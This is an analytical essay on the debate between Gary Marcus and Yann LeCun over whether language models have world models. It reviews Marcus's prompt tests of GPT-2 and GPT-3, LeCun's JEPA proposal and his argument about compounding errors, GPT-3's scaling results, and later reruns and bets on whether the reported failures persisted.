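Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun both argued that language models lack a world model, an internal representation of objects, events and causes that a system can update and use to infer what happens next. They disagreed about how to supply one. Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols, stored knowledge and reasoning of older AI, while LeCun wanted networks to learn how the world works by predicting video and other sensory data, not just text.

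### Marcus's tests of GPT-2

In January 2020, Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. He treated GPT-2 as an experiment on an old philosophical question. Nativists, including Kant, Chomsky and Marcus himself, hold that the mind starts out with substantial structure, such as a grammar or a framework for representing objects and space. Empiricists, whom Marcus associated with John Locke, hold that experience supplies almost everything. GPT-2 had no built-in nouns, sentence trees or objects, but it had 40 gigabytes of text to learn from. Marcus estimated that this was 8 million times as much as a well-known group of empiricist researchers had used in 1996.

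Marcus acknowledged that GPT-2 wrote fluently, stayed on topic, kept to the characters it was given, and handled typing errors. He also noted that it could complete "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", although nobody had given it a table of places and languages.

GPT-2 did much worse when it had to keep track of events. When Marcus described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, it gave the total as five. He reported a similar failure with location in *The Next Decade in AI*, a longer paper from February 2020. He told GPT-2 that he had left his clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, then asked where they were. It answered "at my mom's house". In both cases GPT-2 gave the right kind of answer, a number or a place, but got it wrong.

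Marcus also tried five smaller places in the Athens sentence and found that only one, the Spanish city of Figueres, fit the earlier pattern. GPT-2 completed the sentence for Mykonos with Creole, which is clearly wrong. For Cleveland and Trenton it gave Spanish, which is harder to count as an error. Americans seldom say that they speak fluent English, so a good predictor of text should predict some other language.

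GPT-2's answers also changed from one attempt to the next. Language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they assign. A model that gives "three" a probability of 60% will still get the number of trophies wrong in about two attempts out of five. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model can't count them, though a system that had counted the trophies should put nearly all of its probability on "three".

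Marcus reported one overall figure, an accuracy of about 20.6% for GPT-2 on a pilot benchmark he had presented at a conference in December 2019. He did not say in the essay how many questions the benchmark had or how well people did on it, so the figure adds little to the examples.

Marcus argued from these failures that comprehension is interpretation, and that prediction is only one component of it. People predict words as they read, and they process "blue" faster after "the sky is". But they also understand sentences that surprise them. Shakespeare's audience probably did not expect him to compare somebody to a summer's day, but they understood the comparison. On Marcus's account, understanding the trophy sentence means working out that there are now three trophies on the table, which takes more than knowing that a number comes next.

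The Shakespeare example shows that people can understand without predicting well, but it isn't evidence against Sutskever's claim that a machine which predicts well enough must understand. Prediction and understanding are also hard to separate in the trophy sentence, because the best prediction is "three" and the surest way to reach it is to count. GPT-2's wrong answers show that it predicted badly in such cases, but not that a better predictor would fail in the same way.

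Marcus drew a broader conclusion about blank-slate learning. Researchers had given empiricism every advantage, he wrote, and "thus far it hasn't worked". He also counted the results against Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had predicted in 2015 that "thought vectors" would give machines something like common sense. A vector here is a list of numbers that stands for a word or a thought. Hinton was impressed that one could do arithmetic with them:

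Paris − France + Italy ≈ Rome

GPT-2 works with vectors throughout, and Marcus thought its reasoning was too unreliable to support Hinton's prediction. But one model is a limited test of a theory about learning, and GPT-2's failures showed only that a model of its size was not enough. OpenAI published the larger GPT-3 four months later.

### Marcus's remedy

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus described his goal as robust AI, a system that applies what it knows as reliably and flexibly as an ordinary adult does. He contrasted it with "pointillistic" intelligence, which handles many cases but fails on similar ones. For example, an image classifier might recognize school buses in general but miss one lying on its side on a snowy road.

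One of Marcus's examples of a system with a world model was SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program from around 1971, which answered questions about a small world of blocks. It recorded where each block was, updated the record when a block moved, and reasoned from it. A video game does something similar when it tracks a character's position, health and possessions. A system built this way would record that the clothes are at the dry cleaner's, find no mention in the text of their being moved, and answer from that record. Marcus wrote that GPT-2 had no such model.

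Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, giving the result a large store of knowledge (some of it abstract and causal), and adding reasoning and explicit models of the situation at hand. To show what symbols would contribute, he used a toy problem from his 1998 work. He trained a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as training examples.

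| Input | A person's answer | The network's typical answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The network was trained to copy even binary numbers, which end in 0, so it never saw a 1 in the last place. Training only pushed the last output digit toward 0. Each output digit has its own connections, so what the network learned about copying the other digits did not carry over to the last one. A programmer would avoid the problem by writing one rule, "copy the digit", and applying it to every place.

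This example applies less directly to GPT-2, because a Transformer uses the same parameters at every position in a text, so what it learns at one position is available at the others. Marcus himself had argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks do better when their design lets them apply one operation to any item of a given kind. On that view, the Transformer's success is partly evidence for well-chosen built-in structure, and GPT-2 was less of a blank slate than he suggested in his essay.

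Marcus also answered Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", arguing that its examples, such as Go and speech recognition, come from closed-ended domains, whereas common sense is open-ended. Nobody could have trained a system on millions of repetitions of the Apollo 13 emergency, in which engineers had to improvise an air filter for a damaged spacecraft. Marcus expected computation alone to keep giving spotty results on problems like that.

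Marcus's central claim was that systems without detailed, structured models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". This rules out larger language models only if training on prediction alone will not produce such models of the world. Marcus inferred that it would not from GPT-2's mistakes, but a system can have a partial model of a situation and still make mistakes. The later Othello experiments also count against his inference, since a network trained only on moves learned to represent the board.

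Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, also disputed the inference from wrong answers to the lack of a world model in his Astral Codex Ten post *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. He suggested that people don't have tidy world models either, but messy habits of thought that come close to one when they work well. When he put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, she did only a little better than GPT. If wrong answers proved that a system had no world model, the child would have none. He tested only one child, but the example shows that Marcus needed to identify a pattern of errors that people with world models do not make.

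### The debate with Bengio

Marcus debated Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), on 23 December 2019. The organizers' page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, lists the venue as Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, and the topic as the best way forward for AI. The blogger gigasquid recalled in *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (2020) that Bengio argued deep learning could reach general intelligence within its own paradigm, while Marcus argued it would need symbols and ideas from other disciplines.

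AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reported that the two agreed on hybrid systems but differed over terminology and the history of the methods. According to TechTalks' *The case for hybrid artificial intelligence* (2020), Bengio had called that same month for "system 2" deep learning, named after psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. Such networks would handle new combinations of familiar parts, situations unlike their training data, and cause and effect. Marcus wrote that he was sympathetic to this work but did not think it would be enough.

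Marcus and Bengio kept exchanging replies until New Year's Day, largely about what "deep learning" means. Marcus complained in MIT Technology Review's *Gary Marcus and Danny Lange* that Bengio had defined deep learning as committed only to being neurologically based. Under a definition that broad, a network that learned to manipulate symbols would still count as deep learning, and much of the disagreement would be about the name. The debate was therefore a poor test of the scaling hypothesis. Bengio said Transformers "work incredibly well", but he answered Marcus with a program for new kinds of network rather than larger versions of existing ones.

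### The 157 tests of GPT-3

On 22 August 2020, *MIT Technology Review* published *GPT-3, Bloviator*, by Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who specializes in common-sense reasoning. They argued that GPT-3 had the same weaknesses as GPT-2, despite about a hundred times as much training data. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts.

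The article presents six failures. In one, the reader absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer finds a stain on his suit, and GPT-3 has him go to court in a bathing suit. The cranberry prompt mentions, just before GPT-3's answer, that the reader cannot smell the drink. Passages in which somebody swallows a drink they cannot smell often end in poisoning, and Marcus and Davis thought GPT-3 had followed that pattern regardless of whether grape juice is dangerous.

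They published every test in an online log, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They judged 71 of the 157 tests successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. They had designed the prompts to be hard for current systems and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. When the game gave a reasonable answer, they dropped the prompt without recording it. They wrote that the tests were not a representative sample of anything and that the totals were "essentially meaningless".

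Readers objected that the missing prompts make the log misleading as well as unrepresentative, because nobody can know how many there were. If Marcus and Davis had dropped 20 prompts that GPT-3 would have handled correctly at both of the settings they used, including them would have raised its success rate from 45% to 56%. With 800 such prompts, the rate would have been 95%.

The log still shows that certain failures occurred and how much the results depended on the settings. Marcus and Davis ran most prompts twice, once at a temperature of zero, where GPT-3 always picks the token it rates most probable, and once with some randomness. Among the first 45 tests in the log, GPT-3 succeeded on 14 of 23 at temperature zero and on only 2 of 22 with randomness. At temperature zero, it correctly answered the prompt about a child whose mother was in Barcelona at the birth and whose father was in Tokyo,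 but with randomness it answered incorrectly. Some of the failures in the total therefore came from random sampling when the model had rated a correct continuation as more likely.

Marcus and Davis also graded odd situations strictly. In one prompt, a diner tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. In GPT-3's continuation, the diner has to ask a neighbor to share his spoon, which Marcus and Davis marked as a failure because people don't do that in restaurants. But the prompt was already unrealistic, so a strange continuation may be the best prediction.

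Marcus and Davis expected critics to object that GPT-3 could answer correctly if someone rephrased the question, and they gave an example. When a longer prompt explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others safe, and offered both as options, GPT-3 chose "safe" for the cranberry and grape juice. They replied that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. This is a good argument against relying on GPT-3 for advice, but a weaker one for the claim that GPT-3 had no knowledge of juice, since a system can have knowledge that it uses unreliably. The correct answer is not much evidence that GPT-3 had this knowledge, however, because a random guess between the two options would be right half the time.

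The psychologist Steven Pinker, Marcus's doctoral supervisor, later defended the tests as scientific probes of whether human language works the way GPT-3 does. He added that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children are fairly good at language after three years. The prompts need not be a fair sample for that purpose, because a few clearly inhuman errors would be enough to show a difference. But Marcus and Davis had also used the tests to question whether GPT-3 was an important step toward general intelligence, and Pinker himself noted that a machine can match or exceed a natural system while working differently, as airplanes do.

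Marcus and Davis reran the prompts on a later GPT-3 in 2022 and counted 50% of the answers as successes. Alexander bet a reader of his blog that making models larger would fix this kind of error.

### LeCun's airplanes and the Nabla test

LeCun thought prediction was the main route to intelligence. In talks from this period he compared intelligence to a cake, with self-supervised learning as the bulk of it, learning from labeled examples as the icing, and learning from rewards as the cherry on top. In self-supervised learning, a system hides part of its data and learns to predict that part from the rest, as BERT does with missing words. Language models were the most successful example, so LeCun had no reason to object to how they learned, but he did object to their learning mainly from text.

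Marcus and LeCun's first exchange over GPT-2 began in October 2019, when Marcus posted the model's counting errors on Twitter. By Marcus's account, LeCun dismissed them as a quirk of numbers, which the network had not been specifically trained on. Marcus answered that the problem went beyond arithmetic, because the models did not represent how events unfold over time. He listed their failures with places and objects partly to make that point.

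A year later, LeCun himself criticized GPT-3 in a Facebook post of 27 October 2020. He called it "not very good" at answering questions and holding conversations, and wrote that other approaches did better. He compared scaling up language models to build intelligent machines to "building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon". The Next Web's *Facebook's chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is 'not very good'* (2020) reported the post. Futurism's *Fatal Error* quoted another line, in which he complained that people had "completely unrealistic expectations" of such models.

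LeCun's airplane comparison makes his position clear but gives no reason for it. An airplane cannot reach the moon because its wings and engines need air, and the limits of the atmosphere are well known. To apply the comparison, LeCun had to show that language models also depend on something that runs out.

As evidence, he cited a test of GPT-3 on a range of healthcare tasks by Nabla, a medical technology company that two of his former Facebook colleagues had helped found. GPT-3 seemed helpful for finding information in long documents and for simple administration such as booking appointments, but it lost track of the time limit when a patient could not come after 6 p.m. It made basic errors in diagnosis and had trouble connecting causes with consequences. In one exchange about mental health, it recommended suicide. Nabla concluded that GPT-3 was "nowhere near" ready to help significantly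 in medicine.

OpenAI would have agreed with the practical conclusion, since it already classed healthcare as high-stakes and did not support using GPT-3 for diagnosis. The missed deadline is the kind of failure Marcus had described, in which a system produces a sensible reply without keeping track of the situation. However, Nabla tested one model that nobody had trained for medicine or conversation. Its results help show whether GPT-3 was ready for clinics, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a much larger language model would make the same mistakes.

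### What text leaves out

LeCun gave his reasons more fully in a 2022 essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning, which The Decoder discusses in *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI*. They argued that language holds only a small part of human knowledge, and that people rely on the rest when they read. An IKEA manual, for example, can use pictures alone to explain how to assemble a bookcase. They concluded that a system trained only on language would have a shallow understanding, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe".

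LeCun added numbers in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He put the training text of a large language model at about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. He then estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second:

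16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

By this count, a small child has taken in more than 50 times as much data through vision as the language model has from text.

Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain much more knowledge than a byte of vision. The objection is strong because, at LeCun's rate, an hour of staring at a blank wall delivers 72 gigabytes, more than GPT-2's whole training set, and teaches next to nothing. Marcus had pointed out in 2020 that blind children develop rich internal models and learn language. Their case shows that the number of bytes reaching the eye is a poor measure of what a child learns, but it does not show that text is enough, since they also have touch, hearing and movement.

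LeCun's argument is more convincing when he names specific skills. A 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and a 10-year-old can learn to clear the table and load the dishwasher after being shown once. People plan such actions by imagining what will happen, and LeCun argued they do this mostly without words. A written description of how hard to grip a wet glass leaves out most of what a hand has to do.

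It is less clear why a lack of physical experience should prevent a system from answering questions in words. People write constantly about dropping, spilling and breaking things, and experiments by Patel and Pavlick suggest that text preserves even some of the structure of color and direction. A person who has never handled laundry can still work out that clothes left at the dry cleaner's are still there. LeCun's argument is therefore a reason to expect language models to do badly at housework, while Marcus's extends to the laundry question too.

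In a footnote to the Gradient essay, Marcus called it absurd to blame GPT-2's lack of understanding on the absence of images, since people derive understanding from text alone all the time. He cited the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn". But readers of that story already know about babies, shoes and grief, so the example shows that someone with a world model can understand a sentence without pictures, but not whether anyone could acquire the model from sentences alone. In another footnote, Marcus doubted that adding perceptual data would fix GPT-2's problems, because it would still lack articulated internal models.

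### LeCun's alternative

LeCun defines a world model by what it predicts. If sₜ is the state of the world at time t and aₜ is an action, the model estimates the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

A robot with a good enough f could plan by predicting the results of several actions before choosing one. It could foresee that a glass pushed off the table will fall, and decide not to push it. The state only has to include what matters for the choice, such as the position of the glass, and can leave out the pattern on the tablecloth.

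Learning such a model from video was difficult. A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, so it can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do this properly for every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, a system might expect another wall, but it cannot predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. LeCun said that he and his colleagues had tried for about ten years to train systems to fill in missing parts of images and video, and that this had been essentially a complete failure as a way to learn good representations.

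LeCun proposed an approach called joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network turns a complete image into a representation, a list of numbers that summarizes it, and another network, usually identical, does the same for a damaged version of the image. A third network then predicts the complete image's representation from the damaged one's. Because the system never has to reproduce the image itself, its representations can leave out details such as the carpet. The training method has to prevent the networks from giving every image the same representation, because then every prediction would be correct but the system would have learned nothing.

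LeCun's proposed solution, JEPA, was very different from what Marcus wanted. Its representations are learned lists of numbers, much like the vectors Marcus had criticized, and nobody writes in facts or rules for combining them. Marcus wanted a model in which a person, a coat and a dry cleaner's are distinct items with properties the system can look up and change.

### Errors that compound

In talks from 2023 onward, LeCun also argued that models which produce one token at a time are bound to go wrong in long answers. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that there is no way back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

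P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Chance of an error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If the formula is right, cutting the error rate to a tenth only lets a model write answers about ten times as long with the same reliability, so better training can delay the problem without removing it.

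The formula assumes that errors are independent, so every token is equally likely to be wrong whatever came before it. LeCun has acknowledged that this is a strong assumption. If a model instead misunderstands one question in a hundred and gets every token of that answer wrong, but answers the other 99 perfectly, its error rate per token is 1%, as in the top row of the table, but 99% of its answers are correct at any length.

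The risk of error also need not grow in proportion to length. Many tokens in a long answer only finish a word or a stock phrase. If an answer depends on ten difficult choices, each with a 2% chance of error, it will be correct 82% of the time whether it is 1,000 or 10,000 tokens long.

A model may also notice a mistake and correct it. Suppose it has a 1% chance of going off track at each token and, once off track, a 10% chance of returning at each token. In the long run it will be on track 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, of the time, instead of almost never. People also write long proofs one step at a time, and they manage because they check and revise. The calculation is a good warning about systems that cannot correct their mistakes, but it does not show that a model trained on text must be one of them.

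LeCun's deeper complaint was that language models do not plan. In the 2024 interview he compared them to a distracted person who answers an easy question without thinking. Fridman suggested that a system producing one token at a time could still say something profound if its world model were sophisticated enough. LeCun replied that this assumed the system had such a model, which Marcus had also questioned when discussing the trophies.

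### Where Marcus and LeCun stand in 2026

In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus recalled LeCun's replies of 2019 and wrote that he still stood by his point about world models "100%". He has moved somewhat closer to LeCun on text. In *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, Marcus granted that Browning and LeCun made a strong case that language input alone is not enough. He also complains that LeCun gets credit for a criticism LeCun once resisted. In *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun*, Marcus claims that he was probably the first to argue that large language models would not lead to general intelligence. In September 2026 the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that Marcus disputed that OpenAI's latest flagship model had reached general intelligence.

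LeCun left Meta, formerly Facebook, at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence to develop world models. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, co-founded Nabla. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that LeCun still did not consider large language models a viable path to human-level intelligence.

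## Whether the failures went away as models grew

Most of the specific failures that the skeptics published went away within a few years. It is harder to show that size removed them, because developers soon began to give language models other kinds of training after teaching them to predict text. The clearest evidence about size comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained as a family of eight models that differed in little besides size.

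### Eight sizes of one model

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged and trained it at eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens from the same sources, mostly filtered web pages, with smaller amounts of books and English Wikipedia. Differences in score between them are therefore almost entirely due to size. The loss kept falling along the power law that Kaplan and colleagues had measured, with at most a slight departure, over a further hundredfold increase in computation.

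Brown's group used few-shot prompting instead of fine-tuning, so the models' parameters never changed. The input contained some worked examples of a task and then a new case, as when Radford and colleagues got translations from GPT-2. Usually 10 to 100 examples fit into the 2,048 tokens that the models could process at once. The group also tested each model with one example and with only an instruction.

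"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, took its few-shot approach partly from the critics. It cited HANS and Niven and Kao's work on argument comprehension as evidence that a fine-tuned model may learn the quirks of a narrow training set, so that its score overstates its ability. A model given only 32 examples has much less opportunity to learn such quirks. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system.

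| Task | GPT-3 with examples | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4% | 68.0%, earlier best |
| Answer trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 71.2% | 60.5%, best fine-tuned T5 |
| Complete analogies from the SAT, an American college entrance test | 65.2% | 57%, average applicant |
| Add two-digit numbers | 100% | About 50%, version with 13 billion parameters |
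| Add three-digit numbers | 80.2% | Under 10%, version with 13 billion parameters |
| Answer questions that require arithmetic on a passage (DROP) | 36.5 | 89.1, best fine-tuned system |
| Judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 49.4% | 50%, guessing |
| Recover a word spelled backwards | 0.4% | No size could do it |

In April 2020 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues used LAMBADA to argue against scaling. They noted that doubling the size of the largest models had improved the score by only 1.5 points, and wrote that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". One month later, GPT-3 beat the previous best by 8 points with no examples and by 18 with them. Part of the larger gain came from the format, since the examples made clear that the answer had to be a single word. But the smallest model scored almost 20 points lower in that format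 than without it, so the ability to use the examples also depended on size.

Scores on trivia, translation and a harder set of Winograd schemas rose smoothly with model size. Scores on other tasks changed abruptly. On ANLI, a set of inference questions that people had written to fool language models, all seven smaller models scored about 33%, no better than guessing. The largest did somewhat better. A skeptic who had tested only the seven smaller models would have seen no improvement across a hundredfold increase in size, and would have been wrong to conclude that further increases would not help.

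GPT-3's arithmetic results bear on Bender and Koller's claim that no pure language model could add. To find out whether the model had memorized the sums, Brown's group searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions in the test and found only 17. Its mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. It got only about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit sums right, so whatever procedure it had learned was unreliable.

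The group had tried to keep items from other tests out of the training text, but a bug in the filter left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Their analysis found little effect on most scores, but they marked the results on the Winograd schemas and on PIQA, a test of everyday physics, as possibly inflated.

### The limits that GPT-3's developers named

Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 contradicted itself, lost coherence in long passages, and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. They suspected that reading only from left to right put the model at a disadvantage on WiC and ANLI, which both require comparing two pieces of text. Greater size later turned out to be enough to raise WiC scores above chance. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, 2022) reported this result for Google's PaLM,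 a left-to-right model with 540 billion parameters.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, raised broader doubts close to those of Marcus, LeCun and Linzen. It noted that the training objective gives every token equal weight, although some matter far more than others, and that a useful assistant has to pursue goals as well as predict text. The model had no experience of video or the physical world, and it needed far more text than a person meets in a lifetime, a point for which the paper cited Linzen. The paper concluded that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and that developers would probably have to add something else, such as learning from human judgments, reinforcement learning, or training on images. It thus defended the competence claim without endorsing the strong scaling hypothesis.

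Brown and colleagues also left open whether few-shot prompting teaches a model anything new or only shows it which known task to perform. A model must have learned to translate during training, before it sees the prompt. But when they put random punctuation between the letters of a word, GPT-3 recovered the word 8% of the time from an instruction alone and 67% of the time after seeing examples. Few web pages contain such puzzles, so the model probably learned at least part of the task from the prompt.

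### Marcus's prompts on later models

In *My Bet* (June 2022), Alexander described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model and somebody, usually Marcus, finds simple questions that it gets wrong and concludes that answering them requires real intelligence. A bigger model then answers them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. Alexander predicted that this cycle would continue.

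Alexander tested the claim by giving an updated GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. By his count, it got between five and seven right. It now gave the correct number of trophies on a table, three, and completed a prompt about a person from Mykonos with Greek as the language they spoke. It still failed a prompt about the location of keys left in a pub until Alexander rephrased it as a question. He also gave the updated model six prompts from Marcus and Davis's article on the original GPT-3, and awarded it 4.5 points. One prompt described a table that would not fit through a doorway. The updated model's completion had the table's legs removed, while the original's had the door sawed in half.

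However, Alexander retested only failures, which would produce apparent progress even if nothing had changed. If a model answers each question correctly half the time, at random, and a critic publishes six of its failures, the same model will get about three of them right when asked again. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus passed on this objection from Davis, who pointed out that Alexander's method could not detect answers that had become worse. When Davis reran the whole set, the success rate rose only from 45% to 50%. He found fewer absurd answers and some new correct ones, but some answers had become worse.

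Alexander had also called the newer model bigger, and titled his post accordingly. Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human judgments. The largest InstructGPT had the same 175 billion parameters as GPT-3. If Marcus was right about the model, neither Alexander's six prompts nor Davis's rerun measured the effect of size. The comparison with GPT-2 did involve a much larger model, but that model had also received additional training.

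*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a forum post from 2023, reported that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 of the problems tried, all of which GPT-3 had failed. In the comments, one reader strongly suspected that OpenAI had included Marcus's well-known questions in the training data. Another had reworded a couple of the questions and got equally good answers. Outsiders cannot rule out the suspicion because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, but memorization would less easily explain success on reworded questions.

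Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he argued that the underlying problem, their lack of a model of the world, remained. He offered to bet that he and Davis could still find many failures of physical and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

They therefore made nearly the same predictions about the next model but disagreed about what a remaining failure shows. Finding errors in it within a day would not by itself support Marcus's diagnosis, since Alexander's five-year-old also made errors, scoring 73% to GPT-3's 63%.

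### HANS, negation and pronouns

The linguists' tests had fixed items and scoring rules, which makes them easier to rerun on later models. On HANS, larger models did better than the small BERT that McCoy and colleagues had tested. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Lifu Tu, Garima Lalwani and colleagues traced the improvement to the few fine-tuning examples that contradict the shortcut. Larger models with more pretraining generalized better from these examples, but pretraining helped little when the examples were very scarce.

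Failures on negation were more persistent. In *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023), Yuhui Zhang, Michihiro Yasunaga and colleagues tested models on negated multiple-choice questions. With some models and prompts, larger versions did worse. With others, scores fell and then rose as models grew, and with the most capable models and best prompts, they rose throughout. The group explained that the task requires both answering the original question and understanding the negation. A model that can answer the question but ignores "not" will pick the wrong option, so better knowledge lowers its score until it also learns to handle negation. This makes Kassner and Schütze's finding with BERT look like an early stage of learning, and counts against their suggestion that negation required a new architecture.

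Models beat the Winograd schemas first. GPT-3 scored 88.6% on the original 273 without any fine-tuning. On WinoGrande, a larger set from which researchers had removed items with easy statistical clues, it scored 77.7%, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 87.5% for GPT-4. People score about 94% on WinoGrande. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which Marcus, Davis and Leora Morgenstern wrote with two others, accepted that systems had beaten the test but not that they had acquired common sense.

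| Test | First result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine of Marcus's GPT-2 prompts | GPT-2, January 2020: 0 | Updated GPT-3, June 2022: 5 to 7 |
| Marcus and Davis's full set of GPT-3 tests | GPT-3, August 2020: 45% | Updated GPT-3, June 2022: 50% |
| Fifteen of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 failed | GPT-3: 0 | GPT-4, 2023: 15 |
| Bender and Koller's bear attack | GPT-2, December 2019: useless advice | No scoring rule, so no comparable score |
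| HANS pairs on which the shortcut fails | BERT, 2019: 4% to 16% | Larger models, 2020: better, depending on fine-tuning data |
| Negation | BERT, 2019: top answer often the same with "not" | Negated questions, 2023: larger models better or worse, depending on model and prompt |
| Winograd schemas, GLUE version | May 2019: no system beat the most frequent answer | T5, October 2019: 94.5% |
| WinoGrande | GPT-3, May 2020: 77.7% | GPT-4, 2023: 87.5% |

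These results are too old to describe the models of 2026. The prompts in the first and third rows were also chosen because a model had already failed on them, so those rows start from zero and exaggerate the improvement.

### The bet about pictures

Alexander's 2022 post began with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that turns written descriptions into images. It often included everything in the description but mixed up how those things were related. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox that was wearing lipstick, for example, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared this to treating a sentence as a bag of words. BERT had made a similar mistake on HANS when it ignored who had paid whom.

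A reader called Vitor thought that solving this would take a real internal model of the world, and he bet Alexander $100. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a system could get every detail right in at least one of ten images for each of three out of five descriptions. He claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, but withdrew the claim when Surge AI's raters disagreed.

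| Date | System | Descriptions correct | Who scored it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

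People could disagree about even simple pictures. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander gave it three. Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that Gwern Branwen, the agreed judge, had ruled that he won, and nobody seriously disputed this last result. Alexander also reported that GPT-4o failed a harder description involving a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven with a key. He compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but admitted that he could not prove it.

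The bet is good evidence against Vitor's view that models couldn't make such pictures without some new kind of understanding, unless GPT-4o has acquired it. Alexander had predicted that a successor "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" would solve the problem. The bet is poor evidence for the effect of size, because its terms allowed any method and the two models used different ones. DALL-E 2 built a picture by gradually removing random noise, whereas GPT-4o generated it piece by piece with a network that also handled text.

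In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that GPT-4o had mastered the skill. He asked it to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He argued that developers can train a system on any problem that has been public for three years. His new examples show that the skill was incomplete, but they are harder than the original five because they ask for several unusual objects at once. GPT-4o also correctly drew another of his new descriptions, of a scientist with a frisbee and a basketball. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

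### What Pinker and Aaronson would accept as evidence

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was about to spend a year at OpenAI, joined the dispute of 2022. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) joked that both sides agreed that GPT-3 was astonishing and that it only predicted text, and that they differed only in which of these facts they emphasized.

Pinker doubted that each new model would avoid its predecessor's blunders. Even if it did, he wrote, that would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence, a term he considered meaningless. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. GPT-3 was designed for the goal of extending a text, not for representing the intentions that people use language to express and recognize. He said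 this was why nobody used it to answer email or write a legal brief.

That last remark was soon outdated, because ChatGPT appeared five months later and made such uses common. Pinker could reply that OpenAI had by then trained the model to do what users asked, which is a different goal from continuing a text.

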